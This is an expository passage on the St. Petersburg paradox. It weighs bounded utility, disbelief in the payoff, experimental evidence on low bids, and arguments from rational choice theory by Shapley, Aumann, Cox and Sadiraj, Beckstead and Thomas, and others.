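If the utility of winnings has an upper bound, the expected utility of the game is finite, whatever the prizes. Whether that resolves the paradox depends on what the paradox is, and economists were soon arguing about this. In April 1977 the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published Brito's paper two years earlier, printed two notes by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley and one by Robert Aumann.

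### Disbelief or a bound

Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox — A Con Game?*, an early version of his first note, argued that no rational person would believe the promised payoff. If so, the absurd advice to pay any price comes from assuming that the player is gullible, and valuing money in proportion to its amount may not be a mistake.

A calculation by Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, helps Brito's case. If the bank can pay no more than $2^{25}$ dollars, about 33.6 million, the expected winnings are only 26 dollars. Brito's player trusts the bank to pay any prize but can use only 30 million dollars himself, so he would pay almost the same amount to play.

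But disbelief makes the expected value finite only if the player rules the offer out completely or trusts it less and less as the prizes grow. If the player thinks there is one chance in a million that the offer is genuine, whatever the prize, each possible length of the game adds a millionth of a dollar, and the total is still infinite. Neither kind of disbelief is necessary if utility is bounded. For the player in the 300,000-hour example, a one-in-a-million chance of a genuine game is worth about 0.00003 dollars.

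Aumann (1977), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, took the other side. Hayden and Platt list him among the writers who require utility to be bounded. Neugebauer also groups him with Brito on this point, and puts Shapley with those who appeal to scarce resources. Aumann's examples of prizes that nobody buys, such as entering a monastery, are awkward for Shapley, because doubts about whether a casino has $2^{60}$ dollars don't apply when the prize is a religious experience.

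In his second note, *Lotteries and Menus* (1976), Shapley replied that the two questions are independent, and he argued this in both directions. In one direction, the game can be changed so that utility is bounded and the advice to a player who values every dollar equally still looks absurd. For example, the game could stop after 1,000 tosses and pay nothing if the coin has never landed heads. No prize would exceed $2^{1000}$ dollars, so even this player's utility would be bounded. The game would still be worth 1,000 dollars to him, although it would usually pay very little. A bound gives a believable price only if it is low enough. Brito's argument improves on a bare assumption of boundedness because the length of a life and the cost of an hour's enjoyment give some idea of where the bound lies.

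However, unbounded utility causes trouble even when nothing is left to chance. Shapley's example was a game called "Blank Check". The name suggests a puzzle like one on the website AskPhilosophers, in which a rich aunt sends a signed blank cheque. The recipient may fill in any finite sum, and every extra dollar is worth something. A larger sum would always have been better, so every choice looks irrational.

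Bounded utility gives the player a best sum to write only if utility reaches its maximum at a finite sum. With such a maximum, the player in the 300,000-hour example writes 30 million dollars and could not have done better. If utility instead keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches, a larger sum is always better, though the gain from writing more soon becomes negligible.

### Why people bid so little

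The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the paradox involves no formal contradiction. The conclusion that a rational agent should pay millions for a ticket just seems absurd. That conclusion, like Cramer's question, is about what people ought to do, so an answer need not explain what they actually bid.

Further experiments with shortened games suggest that a ceiling on utility has little to do with the bids. In one that Cox and Sadiraj describe, Cox and colleagues offered people nine versions of the game. Version $N$ stopped after at most $N$ tosses and paid nothing if the coin never landed heads, so its expected winnings were $N$ euros. Each version cost 25 cents less than its expected winnings, and the players used their own money. Anyone who went by expected winnings would have bought all nine, but the players rejected 47 percent of the offers.

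The largest prize was 512 euros, which the experimenters could obviously pay, so doubt about payment is a poor explanation for the refusals. Scarce time is also a poor explanation, since 512 euros would take only a few hours to enjoy at the rate in the 300,000-hour example. In his own experiments, Neugebauer found that bids were about the same for all games with a top prize above 16 euros. He concluded that people ignore improbable outcomes, reasonably assuming that money beyond 16 euros still adds utility.

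If he is right, people should like games in which the improbable outcomes are large losses. Cox and other co-authors tested this with 15 students. A student who accepted a game of up to $n$ tosses received $n$ euros, then had to pay $2^i$ euros if the first heads came on toss $i$. On average the student would break even. Someone who ignored the rare large losses would find longer games more attractive, but refusals rose with the number of tosses, from 40 percent for one toss to 67 percent for three.

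A second experiment, with 86 students, replaced money with time spent waiting in a cabin without books or phones. Thirty-six of them chose between safer and riskier waits, and 27 were risk-seeking. The other 50 faced a wait of 10 or 45 minutes and could gamble on it. Playing a game of up to $n$ tosses took $n$ minutes off the wait, but added $2^i$ minutes if the first heads came on toss $i$. This left the average wait unchanged, so a risk-seeker should have played every time.

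Most students played the short games and refused the long ones. In the 10-minute group, two of the 25 refused every game and nobody accepted all nine. The 45-minute group behaved similarly. The experimenters concluded that neither diminishing utility nor the neglect of small probabilities explains the paradox.

The waiting-time evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. The test of risk attitudes used waits of 5 to 60 minutes, whereas the longest game could add 512 minutes. Someone willing to gamble over half an hour may not be willing to risk losing more than eight hours. The test and the games also involved different students.

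None of this counts against Brito's bound, because two utility functions can agree on every sum up to 512 euros and differ completely at 30 million. Small games can test particular utility formulas, but they cannot show whether utility is bounded. In Cox and Sadiraj's example, a game pays 1, 4, 16 or 64 dollars if the first head comes on toss one, two, three or four, and 256 dollars otherwise. Its expected winnings are 23.50 dollars, but a player with square-root utility should prefer a sure 10 dollars. The experiments do show that people refuse long games even when the prizes are far below any ceiling, so scarce time is not needed to explain low bids. Brito's argument is more promising as an account of what a rational player should pay.

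### A different game or a different player

Many answers to that question replace the game with a more realistic one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people sometimes sincerely offer bets they could not cover. More importantly, it argues that shortened games "are not St. Petersburg", so pricing one of them does not solve the original puzzle. The same objection applies to the playing-time limit. It also applies to Shapley's appeal to disbelief if the puzzle assumes that the player trusts the offer.

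Defenders of the original game have proposed ways to pay its prizes. Neugebauer reports that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand suggested playing for grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, and adds that a central bank could print any money the game required. Jeffrey argued that printing the money would cause inflation, which would keep the expected utility finite.

In Brito's argument, the coin can still land tails any number of times, the bank still pays every prize in full, and the expected winnings remain infinite. The limit on consumption time changes only how much the player benefits from the money, so the objection about changing the game does not apply to it.

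One can still object that Brito's resolution doesn't apply to every player. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a rational gambler who values only money and wants each extra dollar just as much however rich she is. She is not the consumer in Becker's model, so telling her that she will run out of time to spend her winnings gives her no reason to want them less. Brito's answer is therefore relevant if the paradox is about what ordinary people should pay for a chance to consume more, but not if it is about what this gambler should pay.

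Ole Peters changes the question in another way, by averaging over time. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, a player with wealth $w$ who pays $c$ for a ticket and wins $m$ multiplies his wealth by $(w-c+m)/w$. The player should buy the ticket if his wealth would grow over a long series of such rounds. Peters assumes nothing about what money is worth to the player, and he treats each round as instantaneous. His argument requires plenty of time rather than scarce hours. With Menger's steeper prizes, Peters recommends paying any price that cannot bankrupt the player, because later rounds will make up the losses. He accepts that this advice fails if the player cannot keep playing equivalent gambles.

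### Caution at large stakes

Cox and Sadiraj argue that bounded utility replaces one problem with another. Let $B$ be the lowest upper bound on utility, and consider a coin flip that pays $z$ dollars on tails and some enormous sum on heads. Its expected utility is at most

$$\tfrac12 B+\tfrac12 U(z).$$

If $U(z)$ is below $B$, so is this average. Some finite sum therefore has a higher utility than the coin flip, so the player would rather have that sum for certain, however much heads would pay. Cox and Sadiraj call this implausible risk aversion. They prove that it also arises in other theories of choice that use a bounded function of money, including those that give probabilities unequal weight.

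One of their examples uses the function $U(x)=1-e^{-0.29x}$, with $x$ in dollars. A player with this utility prefers a sure 25 dollars to a coin flip between 22 dollars and any other sum, however large. This is absurd, but the absurdity comes as much from the number 0.29 as from the bound. The function reaches half its maximum at 2.39 dollars, and nobody's use for money is half exhausted by then. The player in the 300,000-hour example would need just over 15 million dollars for certain to turn down the same coin flip, and many sensible people would also take that sum over the flip.

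The problem is worse at the ceiling. Suppose this player has exactly 30 million dollars. Losing a dollar would take away 36 seconds of enjoyment, and winning more would add none. He therefore refuses a bet that pays a trillion dollars if it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a dollar. If he had 40 million instead, he would be indifferent to that bet, and he would not mind losing 9 million dollars. Hardly anyone feels this way about money, even people with more than they could spend.

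A smooth curve implies much more reasonable choices. With $U(x)=Bx/(x+c)$ again and $c$ equal to 10 million dollars, someone with 990 million would refuse a 1 percent chance of losing everything, however large the possible gain, but would accept a 1 percent chance of losing a dollar in return for a 99 percent chance of gaining two cents. So Cox and Sadiraj's objection is serious for a flat ceiling, but much weaker for a bound that utility approaches gradually.

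### Arguments from rational choice

The same caution is harder to accept when the prize is not money. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, that chance is less than one in $10^{21}$.

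Refusing any one of these swaps seems timid, but accepting them all seems reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that the only way to avoid both is to deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid in their sense is equivalent to holding that value has an upper bound.

Timidity about money can be sensible. Suppose the devil starts with a sure 100 dollars, and each swap multiplies the prize by ten but slightly lowers the chance of being paid. The player in the 300,000-hour example accepts six swaps. The sixth raises the prize from 10 million to 100 million dollars, of which he can use only 30 million, so he stops there with a 99.4 percent chance of being paid.

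Beckstead and Thomas doubt that boredom could justify the same attitude to extra years of life, and note that nothing like boredom applies to the number of lives saved. If the value of saving lives levels off, the best choice can depend on what happened in remote parts of space and time that nobody can now affect. For Brito's player, the corresponding fact is how much money he already has, which plainly should affect his choice. Recklessness also has a drawback, because a reckless theory ranks even a minute chance of an infinite payoff above the certainty of any finite payoff.

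Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, criticize the preferences behind the paradox for a different reason. Their character Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers her 100 dollars and a ticket to a separate but identical game in exchange for hers. The trip costs only 50 dollars, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

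Brito's player avoids this problem. He values his ticket at about 26 dollars, so he exchanges it for 116 dollars, and he would make the swap after any other result too. This is a point in favour of bounded utility that doesn't depend on what people would bid. But Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's mistake to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if a question has countably many possible answers, and one option is at least as good as another given each of them, then the first option is at least as good overall. Russell and Isaacs argue that a person can satisfy this principle and still have infinite utilities, so they do not conclude that utility must be bounded.

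Some philosophers reply that Lin has done nothing irrational, because rationality does not require a person's choices at different times to be consistent with one another. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally undermine the parallel argument for the finite version of the principle, which is central to standard decision theory.

Peter Fishburn proved that anyone who satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice has bounded utility. The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* proposes revised axioms that allow unbounded utility and admit the St. Petersburg game as a "second-class" option. Fishburn's result therefore supports a bound only for someone with a reason to prefer Savage's axioms to the revised ones.

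Someone persuaded by Brito may still not be certain that he is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a person who maximises expected utility under uncertainty about values must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. A player might be 99 percent sure that scarce time limits the utility of money, but think there is a 1 percent chance that every dollar is worth as much as the one before. If the player can measure utility on the same scale in both cases, the game still has infinite expected utility, as it does for someone who thinks Shapley's con game might be genuine. Beckstead and Thomas mention ways of handling such uncertainty that avoid this result, but a player who needs one of them to reach a finite price is no longer relying on the shortage of time alone.
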